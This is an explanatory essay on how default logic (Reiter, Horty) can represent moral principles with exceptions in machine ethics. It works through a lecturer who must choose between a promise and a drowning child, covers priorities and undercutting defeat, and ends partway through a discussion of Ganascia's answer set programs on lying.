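# Default logic in machine ethics: modelling moral reasoning or only its conclusions

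## Moral rules with exceptions, and two ways to give them to a machine

Researchers in machine ethics try to build machines that make morally acceptable decisions. Many of their designs rely on moral principles, and ordinary moral principles have exceptions. People ought to keep their promises, for example, but not in every circumstance. Default logic, which the computer scientist Ray Reiter published in 1980, is a formal system for such rules. It lets a reasoner draw a conclusion from a premise unless there is information to the contrary. The philosopher Horty (2012) adapted it in *Reasons as Defaults* into a theory of how reasons combine to determine what someone ought to do, and other researchers have since implemented that theory in artificial agents. Whether a machine needs to model moral reasoning in this way is disputed, because it might do just as well with the right answers and no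 model of how a person would reach them.

### The promise and the drowning child

A lecturer has promised her students that she will teach at ten o'clock. On the way to the lecture hall she passes a pond where a small child is drowning. She can pull the child out, but then she will miss the lecture. Nearly everyone agrees that she ought to save the child. In Knoks's version of the case, in *Moral Principles*, the person is on the way to dinner with a friend. Nair and Horty (2014) describe a similar case in *The Logic of Reasons*, in which someone who has arranged a lunch comes across another friend in a canal.

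The problem arises when we write the lecturer's principles as rules without exceptions, "always keep promises" and "always save lives", and apply classical logic to them. In deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation, O(x) means "it ought to be the case that x". The derivation is as follows.

1. If she has promised to teach, then O(teach).
2. If a child is drowning and she can help, then O(save).
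3. She has promised to teach, a child is drowning, and she can help.
4. Therefore O(teach), and also O(save).
5. Saving the child rules out teaching, so O(save) brings O(not teach) with it.
6. Standard deontic logic does not allow an obligation to do something alongside an obligation not to do it, so O(not teach) implies that O(teach) is false.

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. As Knoks points out, the two principles together therefore imply every "ought" statement, including that the lecturer ought to save the child, that she ought to walk on, and that she ought to throw her notes into the pond.

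Nair and Horty show that dropping the ban on conflicting obligations in line 6 does little to save the rules. Suppose you ought to meet Sam for a drink and also ought not to. If you ought to do something, you ought to do whatever it entails, so you ought to meet Sam or throw Sam into a canal. That obligation is consistent with the obligation not to meet Sam, and together they imply that you ought to throw Sam into a canal. Each step looks harmless in ordinary cases. For example, we use the same steps to conclude that a pacifist who must either join the army or do alternative service ought to do the alternative service.

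One could also accept the clash as real and call the case a tragic dilemma, in which the lecturer does wrong whatever she does. That may be the right description of some cases, but it is hard to believe of this one.

### Why a new fact cannot withdraw an old conclusion

Before the lecturer reaches the pond, she knows only about her promise, and from the first rule she concludes that she ought to teach. When she sees the child, she needs to take that conclusion back, but classical logic has no step for doing so.

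The reason is that classical consequence is monotonic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines it, if a set of premises entails a conclusion, so does any larger set that includes those premises. An argument is valid when its conclusion is true in every situation in which its premises are true. An extra premise can only rule out some of those situations, so the conclusion is still true in all the ones that remain. The news about the child therefore adds O(save) to what the lecturer can derive without removing O(teach).

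If she stays with classical logic, she has to change a premise. The promise rule could become "if she has promised to teach and no child is drowning, then O(teach)". This removes the contradiction, but even on an ordinary morning she can no longer derive that she ought to teach until she has established that no child is drowning and that none of the rule's other exceptions applies.

In a nonmonotonic logic, new premises can remove a conclusion. In the standard example, you learn that Tweety is a bird and conclude that he can fly, since birds typically do. You then learn that Tweety is a penguin, so you stop believing that he can fly, though you still believe that he is a bird. This kind of inference is defeasible, meaning that it holds unless something counts against it. On one interpretation, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the conclusion need only be true in the most normal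 situations that fit the premises. The most normal situations in which Tweety is a penguin are not among the most normal situations in which he is a bird, so a conclusion that holds for normal birds can fail for him.

Moral philosophers had a similar idea well before computer scientists did. In 1930 W. D. Ross described prima facie duties, which bind unless a weightier duty conflicts with them. His list includes keeping promises and helping people in need. The lecturer has both of these prima facie duties, but her actual duty, all things considered, is to save the child. Her promise still counts for something, which would explain why she owes her students an apology in the afternoon.

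Knoks builds formal models of two ways to make this precise. On the first view, principles are contributory. A promise only ever counts in favour of keeping it, the child's danger counts in favour of a rescue, and in this situation the danger has more weight. On the second view, principles are hedged. The promise principle has a built-in "unless" clause that covers children in danger, so it never applied at the pond. Philosophers usually present these as rival views, because the conflict at the pond is real on the first and only apparent on the second. Knoks's hedges differ from the classical repair above. The lecturer may apply a hedged rule without first proving that the exception is absent, as long as the facts she has do not establish it.

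### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid machines

Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, reviewed 49 papers that describe 48 machines with some ethical theory built in. They trace the usual classification of such work to a 2005 paper by Colin Allen and others, which divides it into top-down approaches that start from a theory, bottom-up approaches that learn, and hybrids. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, explain that a top-down designer installs ethical principles directly in the machine, while a bottom-up designer typically has the machine learn norms from experience. In the lecturer's case, the top-down designer would write down principles about promises and rescues, while the bottom-up designer would collect many situations and people's verdicts on them, then train a system to predict the verdict.

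Hybrids differ in what they leave to machine learning. Michael and Susan Anderson built health care systems based on Ross's duties, and Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, describe how one of them decides whether to notify a supervisor when a patient refuses a medicine of small benefit. The Andersons score each option on avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy, in that order: notifying gets (0, 1, −2) and not notifying gets (0, −1, 2). Ethicists supply the correct answer for this case (do not notify) and for its variants, and a learning program searches for a general principle that fits all the answers. The system therefore takes its duties from theory but learns how to weigh them from the ethicists' verdicts. Kim and colleagues would limit machine learning to supplying facts, such as whether drivers would still make way for ambulances if every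 ambulance used its siren on every trip, and would base the moral judgment entirely on principles.

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) describes a more recent hybrid, an agent that uses Horty's version of default logic. The agent has a reason to wait in front of a bridge and a reason to rescue a drowning person from the water, and no available action serves both. It starts with no ranking of the two reasons, so it picks one at random, and in the worked example it waits. A "moral judge" who ranks rescue higher then sends feedback, which the agent can use to improve its ranking.

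These categories classify machines by where their moral content comes from. They don't settle how a machine should reach an answer when keeping a promise conflicts with saving a drowning child. A top-down designer can write the principles as defaults, or as a long list of classical rules with every exception spelled out. A bottom-up designer can train the machine on verdicts alone, or on verdicts together with the reasons people give for them.

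### Verdicts, and three things "process" can mean

Should the machine, then, reproduce the reasoning that sets the promise aside, or is it enough that it returns "save the child"?

People often put this as a choice between process and outcome, and both words can mislead. "Outcome" here means the verdict that an act is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, not the consequences of the act. *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005) uses the word this way for a machine that would sort acts into those three categories by testing them for consistency. If the lecturer wades in and the child dies anyway, the consequences are terrible, but her verdict was still correct. Someone who cares only about verdicts need not be a consequentialist, and could hold that some acts are wrong whatever good they do.

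"Process" covers at least three things:

- the steps a human mind goes through on the way to a judgement, which psychologists study;
- the structure of reasons that justifies the judgement, whether or not anyone goes through it step by step;
- the steps a program executes.

Part of this separation is familiar from the theory of action. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker and Kim (2019) hold that an action can be explained both by a mechanism, such as a brain or a circuit running an algorithm, and by the reasons the agent can give for it. A mosquito's bite has only the mechanical explanation. In their earlier paper, they insist that these reasons are the conditions an agent takes to justify the act, not psychological causes or motives.

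Two systems can agree on every verdict and differ in all three respects. A program could have a promise rule and a rescue rule, rank rescue higher at the pond, and work out its answer afresh each time. Its programmer could then run it on every situation it can represent and store the answers in a table for a second program to look up. The computation differs because only the first program derives its answers from the rules. The reasons also differ. In the first program, the promise counts in favour of teaching but is outranked. In the second, the table lists "save" for "promise, drowning child", and nothing marks the promise as a reason for anything. As a theory of the lecturer's mind, the first program implies that she registers the promise and sets it aside, while the second implies that she recognises a type of situation and acts. Both theories could be false, since a person who jumps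 into a pond may think only of the child.

The later Hooker and Kim paper uses a less artificial version of the ambulance example. A designer gives a self-driving ambulance a separate instruction for each pair of locations and each time of day, and every instruction permits the siren on non-emergency trips where it would save time. Another designer could get the same behaviour from one general rule that permits the siren whenever it is faster. Hooker and Kim judge a rule by whether its reasons would still hold if everyone with those reasons acted on them. Each narrow instruction passes because it applies too rarely to change other drivers' habits, but the general rule fails because drivers would soon ignore all sirens. Anyone judging the reasons therefore has to know which description gives the real one, and can't determine this from the ambulance's behaviour.

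Moral theories can also differ even when their verdicts agree. Knoks proves that the model with contributory principles is equivalent to a fragment of the model with hedged ones, and takes this to suggest that the two views are closer than philosophers have thought. Someone who cares about the structure of reasons could reply that the equivalence shows how much we miss by comparing only conclusions.

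The philosopher Gilbert Harman drew a distinction between inference and implication that matters for what a logic can contribute here. Inference is a change in what someone believes, while implication is a relation between propositions that holds whether or not anyone believes them. Suppose the lecturer believes that she has promised to teach and that anyone who makes a promise ought to keep it. These beliefs imply that she ought to teach, but it does not follow that she should come to believe it. She may look at the pond and give up the general rule instead. Monotonicity is a property of implication, so people who accept classical logic still change their minds, but classical logic gives no guidance on which belief to give up.

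Nonmonotonic logics don't fall neatly on either side of this distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates an epistemological approach to defeasible reasoning, which studies it as a process of adding to one's knowledge, from a logical approach, which studies it as a consequence relation between propositions. It also describes a connection between the two, reporting that David Makinson and Peter Gärdenfors showed that a theory of how beliefs change can be used to define nonmonotonic consequence relations, one for each initial state of belief. A machine that computes what follows from a set of defaults therefore has an unusual kind of implication relation, but the claim that it models how the lecturer reasons needs separate evidence.

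Researchers take three main positions on what to give the machine. Some would build it around a nonmonotonic logic such as Horty's, in which the promise and the child's danger are both defeasible reasons, so that the system's structure mirrors moral reasoning. Others hold that only the verdicts matter, so designers may write the exceptions into the rules or have a system learn the verdicts from cases. Still others doubt that any logic, monotonic or not, can determine when a moral principle gives way.

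## How default logic derives an obligation

All three positions depend on what a nonmonotonic logic can do with a case like the lecturer's. Default logic adds one kind of rule to classical logic. Reiter's default has a prerequisite, a justification and a conclusion, which fit on one line:

prerequisite : justification / conclusion

A reasoner who has established the prerequisite, and has nothing that contradicts the justification, may draw the conclusion. The lecturer's principle about promises becomes

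promise : teach / teach

If an agent has promised to teach, and nothing she has established rules out teaching, she may conclude "teach". In a moral default, the conclusion stands for the act that the prerequisite favours, not a prediction that she will do it. We introduce "ought" later, when we interpret the sets of conclusions that the defaults produce.

A default's prerequisite must be established, but its justification can be presumed unless there is evidence against it. Antoniou (1998), in *A tutorial on default reasoning*, illustrates this with the presumption of innocence, written as "accused : innocent / innocent". A court has to establish that someone stands accused, but it presumes they are innocent unless there is evidence of guilt. Antoniou adds that we may adopt such a rule even when its conclusion is not the most probable one, because the alternative could be disastrous. Defaults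 therefore need not be statistical generalisations like "birds typically fly", which matters if they are to represent moral principles.

### Reiter's extensions

A default theory, as Reiter defined it, consists of a set of facts W and a set of defaults D. Defining what follows from it is harder than in classical logic because one default can undermine another. For example, "teach" may be consistent with all the facts but conflict with a conclusion drawn from another default. Reiter's solution was to start with a candidate for the complete set of conclusions and then test it.

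Call the candidate E. Let Γ(E) be the smallest set of sentences that meets these conditions:

1. Γ(E) contains every fact in W.
2. Γ(E) contains everything that follows from its own members by classical logic.
3. If φ : ψ / χ is a default in D, φ is in Γ(E), and ¬ψ is not in E, then χ is in Γ(E).

The symbol ¬ means "not". A default with several justifications must pass the test in condition 3 for each of them. E is an extension of the theory when it is a fixed point of the operation Γ, meaning that Γ(E) = E.

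The definition uses the candidate E only to determine which defaults are blocked. Everything else has to come from the facts and the unblocked defaults. If that construction gives back exactly E, then E is a stable place for a reasoner to stop. Requiring the smallest set that meets the conditions excludes conclusions that support only themselves. For example, given the default "promise : promise / promise" and no facts, we cannot conclude that the lecturer made a promise, because the smallest set leaves the promise out.

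Reiter's own example of a theory with two extensions is the "Nixon Diamond". The facts are that Nixon is a Quaker and a Republican, and the defaults are

- Quaker : pacifist / pacifist
- Republican : ¬pacifist / ¬pacifist

One candidate extension consists of the facts, "pacifist", and whatever follows from them. It blocks the Republican default by contradicting its justification, but it does not block the Quaker default. Applying the Quaker default to the facts then yields "pacifist" and reproduces the candidate, so the candidate passes the test. The candidate with "not a pacifist" instead passes in the same way. The candidate that contains only the facts and their consequences fails, because it blocks neither default and applying both produces a contradiction. The theory has exactly two extensions, and nothing in it favours either.

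*Reasons as Defaults* (Thomason 2012), a review of Horty's book of the same name, describes two ways to recover a single set of conclusions. A credulous reasoner picks one extension, perhaps arbitrarily. A skeptical reasoner accepts only what the extensions have in common, and so forms no view on whether Nixon is a pacifist.

Some theories have no extension. Antoniou's example is the default "true : a / ¬a", whose prerequisite always holds. A candidate extension without ¬a fails because the default applies and adds ¬a. A candidate with ¬a fails because ¬a blocks the default and nothing else supplies ¬a. Reiter proved that a theory always has an extension if all its defaults are normal, meaning that each default's justification is the same as its conclusion. The defaults in the Nixon and lecturer examples are normal.

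Normal defaults also avoid a second oddity of Reiter's logic, which is that the assumptions behind different defaults may contradict each other. Antoniou describes a traveller who packs a sweater if the weather may be bad and a swimsuit if it may be good, and who sensibly takes both. But contradictory assumptions cause trouble when a robot has two arms and one is broken, though we don't know which. By default an arm is usable unless it is broken, so the theory's extension includes the conclusion that both arms are usable. With normal defaults, every assumption becomes a conclusion, so the assumptions must all be consistent with each other.

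The drawback of normal defaults is that they can't by themselves express how one principle limits another. In another of Antoniou's examples, Bill is a high school dropout, dropouts are typically adults, and adults are typically employed. Both defaults are reasonable, but together they imply that Bill is employed, which is not a safe guess about a dropout. One remedy is to add a condition to the second default's justification so that the default no longer applies to dropouts. Another, which Horty uses, is to rank the defaults.

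### Horty's priorities and scenarios

Horty uses only normal defaults, so he can leave out the justification and write X → Y, with X as the premise and Y as the conclusion. The arrow stands for a rule of inference, not the "if... then" of classical logic. His basic default theory has three parts, ⟨W, D, <⟩, where δ < δ′ means the default δ′ has higher priority than δ.

The ordering of defaults has to be transitive, and no default may rank above itself, but some pairs may be unranked. Nair and Horty give two reasons for allowing this. First, some considerations seem too different to compare, as with Sartre's student, who felt that he ought to leave and fight with the Free French, and also that he ought to stay and care for his mother. Second, two considerations may be easy to compare without either being stronger, as when you have accidentally promised a private dinner on the same evening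 to each of two identical twins.

A ranking, where there is one, can be based on specificity (information about penguins takes precedence over information about birds), reliability (a meteorologist over a passer-by) or authority (a colonel over a major), all of which Nair and Horty mention. It can also come from a moral judge's feedback. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, suggests that a group of the system's stakeholders could act as the judge, though in her prototype a rule-based module simulates the feedback. The ranking is an input to the logic, which determines what follows from it.

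A scenario S is any subset of the defaults. We can think of it as a proposal about which defaults to go along with. Prem(δ) is the premise of a default, Conc(δ) its conclusion, and Conc(S) the set of all the conclusions in the scenario. The symbol ⊢ means "classically entails", and ∪ joins two sets. *Acting for the Right Reasons* restates Horty's definitions, which in a slightly simplified notation are:

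- Triggered(S) = {δ in D : W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ Prem(δ)}
- Conflicted(S) = {δ in D : W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ ¬Conc(δ)}
- Defeated(S) = {δ in D : for some δ′ in Triggered(S), δ < δ′ and W ∪ {Conc(δ′)} ⊢ ¬Conc(δ)}
- Binding(S) = the defaults in Triggered(S) that are in neither Conflicted(S) nor Defeated(S)

A default is triggered when the facts and the conclusions of the scenario establish its premise. It is conflicted when they contradict its conclusion, and defeated when a triggered default of higher priority has a conclusion incompatible with its own. A scenario S is proper when S = Binding(S), meaning that it contains all the defaults that bind in it and no others. Horty's full definition also requires that the scenario can be built up from the facts, which serves the same purpose as "smallest" in Reiter's. The cases below all meet this requirement. The extension of a proper scenario is everything that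 follows from W ∪ Conc(S).

This is another fixed point. The scenario determines which defaults bind, and the binding defaults have to make up the scenario.

### The lecturer at the pond

For the lecturer, W contains three sentences: she has promised to teach, a child is in danger, and she cannot both teach and save the child. In symbols, W = {promise, danger, ¬(teach ∧ save)}, where ∧ means "and". There are two defaults:

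- δ₁: promise → teach
- δ₂: danger → save

With two defaults there are four scenarios. The facts alone trigger both defaults in every scenario, so only conflict or defeat can rule a default out.

| Scenario | Conflicted | Binding, no priority | Binding, δ₁ < δ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ (no defaults) | none | δ₁ and δ₂ | δ₂ |
| {δ₁} | δ₂ | δ₁ | none |
| {δ₂} | δ₁ | δ₂ | δ₂ |
| {δ₁, δ₂} | δ₁ and δ₂ | none | none |

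In the third column, the lecturer has no ranking of the defaults. If she accepts neither default, both bind, so she has left them out without grounds. If she accepts both, her conclusions are inconsistent with the facts. Together they entail everything, including the negation of each conclusion, so neither default binds. The scenario {δ₁} is proper because "teach" and the facts entail that she does not save the child, so the rescue default is in conflict and only the promise default binds. The scenario {δ₂} is proper by the same reasoning with the defaults swapped. There are therefore two proper scenarios, one in which she teaches and one in which she saves the child, just as Nixon was a pacifist in one extension and not in the other.

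If the rescue default has higher priority, it defeats the promise default in every scenario, because it is triggered whatever she does and saving the child rules out teaching. The scenario {δ₁} is no longer proper, since its only member is not binding. That leaves {δ₂} as the only proper scenario, and its extension contains "save" and "not teach".

Suppose instead that she knows only about her promise, as she did before she reached the pond. Then only the promise default is triggered, and the single extension contains "teach". Adding the facts about the child removes that conclusion, although the promise default remains unchanged in D and its premise remains in W. This cannot happen in classical logic, where adding premises never removes a conclusion.

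The clash between the two acts is one of the given facts. *Acting for the Right Reasons* also treats compatibility as a given for its agent at the bridge, where both rules bind whenever the agent can both wait and rescue. Similarly, if the lecturer could save the child and still be on time, she would have one proper scenario containing both defaults. Nair and Horty warn that beliefs about whether acts are compatible may themselves need defeasible support, for instance from what she knows about the buses. She has to settle whether the two acts are compatible before she weighs them. Otherwise she might decide that she ought to do both and, since "ought" implies "can", infer that she can.

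The promise remains a reason even after it is overridden. On Horty's account, a reason is the premise of a triggered default, and the promise default is still triggered in the winning scenario. The extension does not record this, since it is just a set of sentences that includes "not teach". *Non-monotonic Reasoning in Deductive Argumentation* (2018) contrasts default logic, which suppresses such inconsistencies, with formal argumentation, which presents them as arguments and counterarguments. Finding the overridden reasons therefore requires looking at the scenario and its triggered defaults as well as the conclusions.

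A stronger default also defeats only the defaults it conflicts with. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics* (Parent, 2026) discusses an etiquette example of Horty's with three rules: you ought not to eat with your fingers, you ought to put your napkin on your lap, and if you are served asparagus, you ought to eat with your fingers. When you are served asparagus, the asparagus rule should override the general rule about fingers, but you should still put your napkin on your lap. If we write the rules as defaults and rank the asparagus rule above the finger rule, the only proper scenario contains the asparagus rule and the napkin rule.

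### When someone else is already in the water

Suppose a lifeguard has reached the child and is bringing her in. The child is still in danger, so the premise of the rescue default is still true. Yet most people would say that the lecturer may walk on and give her lecture. The lifeguard's arrival removes the lecturer's reason to go in herself without supplying a stronger reason against saving children.

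Nair and Horty credit the philosopher John Pollock with first distinguishing this kind of defeat, which he called undercutting, from rebuttal by a stronger opposing reason. If Eric says that Tweety is a bird and Rachael says that Eric is unreliable, you lose your reason to believe that Tweety is a bird but gain no reason to believe that he isn't.

To represent this, Horty gives every default a name inside the language, so that one default can be about another. Let d₂ name the rescue default. The sentence Out(d₂) takes it out of consideration, and a new default supplies that sentence:

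- δ₃: lifeguard → Out(d₂)

The definition of "triggered" must now be amended so that a default is triggered only if the facts and the scenario's conclusions establish its premise and do not entail that the default is out. When the facts include the lifeguard, the only proper scenario is {δ₁, δ₃}, so the lecturer ought to teach. The lifeguard default excludes the rescue default, so the rescue default, however high its priority, can no longer defeat the promise default.

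The difference from rebuttal is easiest to see without the promise. If she is just out for a walk and a lifeguard already has hold of the endangered child, the only extension contains neither "save" nor "not save", so she is free to help or not. If the designer had instead written "lifeguard → not save" and ranked it above the rescue default, the extension would have contained "not save". That is a different moral claim, though it might be right if a second swimmer would get in the lifeguard's way.

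A default that excludes another can also be excluded. If the lifeguard gets a cramp, the designer can add a default from the cramp to Out(d₃), which removes the lifeguard default. The rescue default is then triggered again and defeats the promise, so the lecturer ought to save the child. In Nair and Horty's version, Eric's report counts again when Susan tells you that Rachael is unreliable.

### Reasoning about which reason is stronger

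So far the designer has written the priority of rescue over promises into the theory. But people argue about such rankings and give reasons for them, as lawyers do explicitly when a dispute depends on which of two considerations matters more. Nair and Horty contrast Pollock, who treated the strength of a reason as fixed, with Horty, who lets a reasoner infer it. Horty's method draws on earlier research on AI and law.

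The method again relies on names for defaults. The sentence d₁ ≺ d₂ ranks the promise default below the rescue default, and it can be the conclusion of a default like any other. Suppose the lecture can be repeated next week:

- δ₄: repeatable → d₁ ≺ d₂

The theory no longer has a fixed ordering. W now includes the general requirements on a ranking, and each scenario is tested under the ranking that follows from W and the scenario's own conclusions. Only {δ₂, δ₄} is proper. In it the lecturer accepts that rescue ranks higher, which defeats the promise default, so the defaults that bind are exactly the ones the scenario contains. In {δ₁, δ₄} she accepts the same ranking but teaches anyway, even though the promise default is defeated and does not bind. The scenario {δ₁} avoids the ranking by leaving out δ₄, but it fails because δ₄ is triggered and nothing opposes it.

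Her department could complicate matters with a handbook that puts teaching duties first:

- δ₅: handbook → d₂ ≺ d₁

A ranking can't place each default below the other, so δ₄ and δ₅ conflict, and the theory again has two proper scenarios. In one she accepts the argument from repeatability and saves the child, and in the other she accepts the handbook and teaches. To resolve the conflict, she needs a reason to rank δ₅ below δ₄, for example that a handbook has no authority over matters of life and death. Adding this reason as a default with the conclusion d₅ ≺ d₄ defeats the handbook default and leaves one proper scenario, in which she saves the child.

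Nair and Horty admit that the arrangement may sound circular, since the ranking guides the same reasoning that establishes it. But the definition doesn't require the lecturer to finish ranking her reasons before she begins to reason, which would make the circle vicious. It tests whether a complete set of acts and rankings supports itself. We can write "the handbook has no authority here" as a default in this logic, but the logic gives us no grounds for believing it, so the moral argument still has to come from elsewhere.

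### From extensions to oughts

When a theory has one extension, it is natural to say that the lecturer ought to do whatever acts the extension contains. When it has several, we need a rule for reading obligations off them. Horty developed two, each of which captures a different intuition about moral conflict:

- On the conflict account, O(Y) holds if Y is in at least one extension.
- On the disjunctive account, O(Y) holds if Y is in every extension.

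(Y should be an act. Every extension also contains the facts in W, and nobody wants to conclude that the child ought to be drowning.)

On the conflict account, the lecturer without a ranking ought to teach and ought to save the child, since each act appears in at least one extension. She also ought not to teach. She faces a moral dilemma, and whatever she does, she will fail to do something she ought to have done. It does not follow that she ought to do both, because no extension contains both acts.

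That restriction also blocks the argument that you ought to throw Sam in a canal. The obligation to meet him or throw him in comes from an extension in which you meet him, and the obligation not to meet him comes from another. The argument has to combine sentences from the two, and the conflict account provides no way to do so. The pacifist still has an obligation to do alternative service, because the requirement to do either army or alternative service doesn't conflict with the reason to stay out of the army, so one extension contains both conclusions.

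On the disjunctive account, the lecturer whose reasons are unranked ought to teach or save the child, but she has no separate obligation to teach and none to save the child. Obligations can't conflict on this account if the theory has an extension and its extensions are consistent, because if Y and its negation were both obligatory, every extension would have to contain both. Sartre's student ought to fight or stay with his mother, and he does nothing wrong whichever he chooses. On the conflict account, he has both obligations and must fail one of them.

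It is hard to say which account is right. Thomason is convinced by Horty's case that the standard arguments against conflicting obligations fail even for all-things-considered obligations, and he concludes that both accounts are viable. The twins example seems to me to support the disjunctive account, since either dinner would do, but the friend who dines alone may well feel that you owed her that dinner.

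Horty noticed a difficulty with disjunctive obligations. "Teach or save" is in both extensions, but each reaches it by a different route, which makes it what logicians call a floating conclusion. *Intuitions and the modelling of defeasible reasoning* discusses Horty's main example, in which a man must decide quickly about an investment after his brother and sister give him conflicting testimony. The investment is secure if either sibling is right. Horty thinks the man may reasonably withhold judgement, since each testimony undermines the credibility of the other. The paper replies that such examples tempt readers to add a further default without noticing, and that writing that default down removes the unwanted conclusion. The worry has less force for promises than for testimony. If two witnesses contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, but a promise to one twin is no evidence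 that you never made a promise to the other.

If the lecturer has not ranked rescue against her promise, neither account settles what she is to do next. Thomason observes that an agent needs specific intentions, and that what several plans have in common may not be a coherent plan. One way around this is to choose at random, as the agent at the bridge does. Once the lecturer ranks rescue above her promise, there is only one extension, and on both accounts she ought to save the child.

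### Fixed points and steps

The derivation at the pond tests each of the four complete scenarios in the table, but it does not describe the lecturer's thinking. *Acting for the Right Reasons* describes a proper scenario as the set of defaults that an ideal reasoner would choose, but the definition does not specify the steps by which she would reach that set. Reiter's definition does not specify the steps either, since it can be used to test an extension only after someone has proposed one.

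Antoniou's tutorial gives an equivalent, step-by-step account of Reiter's extensions. The reasoner applies defaults one at a time and keeps two sets. The In-set contains the facts, the conclusions of the defaults applied so far, and everything that follows from these. The Out-set contains the negations of those defaults' justifications, which must not end up in the In-set. A default is applicable if its prerequisite is in the In-set and the negation of its justification is not. A process is a sequence of different defaults, each applicable when it is applied. It is successful if the In-set and the Out-set share no members, and closed if no applicable default remains unused. The extensions are exactly the In-sets of the processes that are both successful and closed.

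The possible processes form a tree, with the facts at the root and a branch for each applicable default. For the unranked lecturer, the tree has two branches:

1. At the root, the In-set contains the facts and what follows from them, and the Out-set is empty. Both defaults are applicable.
2. On one branch she applies the promise default. "Teach" goes into the In-set, and "not teach" into the Out-set.
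3. The In-set now entails "not save", so the rescue default is no longer applicable. The process is closed and successful, and she has reached the extension in which she teaches.
4. On the other branch she applies the rescue default first, and arrives in the same way at the extension in which she saves the child.

With normal defaults every process succeeds, so a reasoner can work forward without looking ahead. With other defaults a process can fail. Suppose the lecturer sets off if she may assume that the hall is open, and concludes that it is closed if she may assume that the notice on its door is accurate. If she applies the first default and then the second, "the hall is closed" ends up in both sets and the process fails. In the only extension, she believes the notice and never applies the first default. She could reach this extension by backtracking from the failed branch, or by knowing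 in advance which branch to avoid.

Some variants change the rule for such cases. In Witold Łukaszewicz's version, which *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) uses, a default's consistency condition must hold both before and after the default is triggered. A lecturer who had already set off would then not apply the default about the notice, and "she sets off" would belong to a separate extension. The order in which she considers the defaults would therefore affect which conclusions she can end with.

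Even Antoniou's steps don't show anyone changing her mind. Within a process, the In-set only grows, and a process that fails is discarded entirely. When the lecturer sees the child, the facts in W change, and the calculation restarts from a new root. The logic gives what she should conclude before and after seeing the child, so the two can be compared, but it doesn't describe how she gets from one to the other.

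Priorities add to the difference between the definition and any procedure. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) treats the ordering as an instruction about which default to apply first. This gives Horty's answer in the pond example, because the lecturer applies the rescue default first, which blocks the promise default. But in Horty's definition a priority is a condition on the finished scenario, and the two readings can give different answers when a low-ranking default triggers a high-ranking one that was not available at the start.

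Horty's definitions don't fix the steps a reasoner takes, though Parent's term for their semantics, "operational", can hide this. He means that the system obtains obligations by applying procedures to an explicit set of norms, whereas rival systems rank possible worlds from better to worse. That is a claim about what gives an obligation its meaning, and it leaves open what a person or a program does first. The algorithm in *Acting for the Right Reasons* tests every scenario, which means four tests for two defaults and 1,024 for ten. When there are no priorities, a program that followed Antoniou's tree could reach the same extensions in a different way. Someone who claims that default logic models the lecturer's reasoning could mean that it captures how her reasons bear on her verdict, and Horty's definitions are detailed enough to assess that claim. If they mean the steps she takes, they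 have to add a procedure, because the definitions are compatible with many.

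## The case for modelling the reasoning

Researchers who want a machine to work through moral reasons reject what Koons and Seung (1997), in *Defeasible Reasoning and Moral Dilemmas*, call the Classical Deductivist Model. On this model, moral truth is consistent and leaves no question open, and every particular moral truth can be deduced from general principles that have no exceptions. Koons and Seung attribute it to utilitarians, Kantians and relativists. If it were correct, a machine would need only the right principles and a classical theorem prover. The arguments against the model are independent of one another. Some support default logic in particular, while others support any system with explicit reasons.

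### Rules that survive their exceptions

*Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics* (Ganascia, 2007) compares theories of lying using the case of someone in occupied France who is hiding a friend at home when the Gestapo ask where he is. Most people would lie. Someone who sees a black swan concludes that "all swans are white" is false, but people who lied to the Gestapo would not conclude that "do not lie" was a false rule. They would keep following it afterwards and would still expect a justification for any other lie.

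When people call moral rules defaults, they mean that an exception limits a rule without refuting it, and that someone can understand the rule and act on it before hearing of any exceptions. If the rule were a classical conditional with a long list of exceptions, nobody would know the rule without knowing the whole list.

Ganascia reports this view as common but does not argue for it. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, also call it common understanding, in nearly the same words, so their paper adds little independent support. Ganascia tries the idea out by writing programs for three moral theories that differ on the lie.

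### Ganascia's three programs

The programs use answer set programming, in which a designer writes down rules and a general-purpose solver finds the sets of statements that the rules support. A rule for the lecturer might be

```
teach ← promise, not emergency
```

The statement on the left follows if everything on the right holds. The word "not" stands for negation as failure, so "not emergency" holds whenever the program cannot derive an emergency. The classical ¬emergency would require proof that there is no emergency. In Reiter's notation the rule is the default "promise : ¬emergency / teach".

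The solver tests a candidate answer set much as Reiter tests an extension. It discards every rule with a "not" in front of something the candidate contains, then checks that the facts and the remaining rules give back exactly the candidate. With only the promise as a fact, the answer set is {promise, teach}. Adding the emergency removes "teach" and makes the answer set {promise, emergency}. Like a default theory, a program may have several answer sets or none, and a designer can add constraints to rule some out. Ganascia chose this method partly because most solvers for the older nonmonotonic logics were very inefficient.

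Ganascia's Aristotelian program compares the worst consequences of the available actions to pick an action that is not unjust. The programmer has to supply the values. Ganascia enters lying and murder as bad, and each counts as worse than anything else unless it is shown to be better. Half of the answer sets then contain telling the truth, which leads to the friend's murder, and half contain lying. To get only the lie, Ganascia has to add that a lie is better than a murder, and he concedes that no general principle in the system justifies this.

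The Kantian program takes the maxim "I" act on, copies it to everyone, and requires that the resulting society contain someone who can be trusted. It uses no ranking of better and worse. If I adopt lying as my maxim, everyone lies, nobody can be trusted, and the requirement fails. Under the program, I must therefore tell the truth and give up my friend. This excludes a general right to lie, but adding a rule that Peter lies to prevent murders does not violate the requirement, because it makes only Peter untrustworthy.

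Benjamin Constant, Kant's contemporary, objected that morality contains many principles, some more specific than others, and that we should apply the one that best fits the situation. One of his specific principles is that you need not tell the truth to someone who does not deserve it. In simplified notation, with X for the person asking and C for a consequence, Ganascia encodes it like this:

```
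principle(tell(X, truth)) ← not undeserving(X)
principle(tell(X, lie))   ← undeserving(X)
undeserving(X) ← worst_consequence(tell(X, truth), C),
                 worse(C, tell(X, lie))
```

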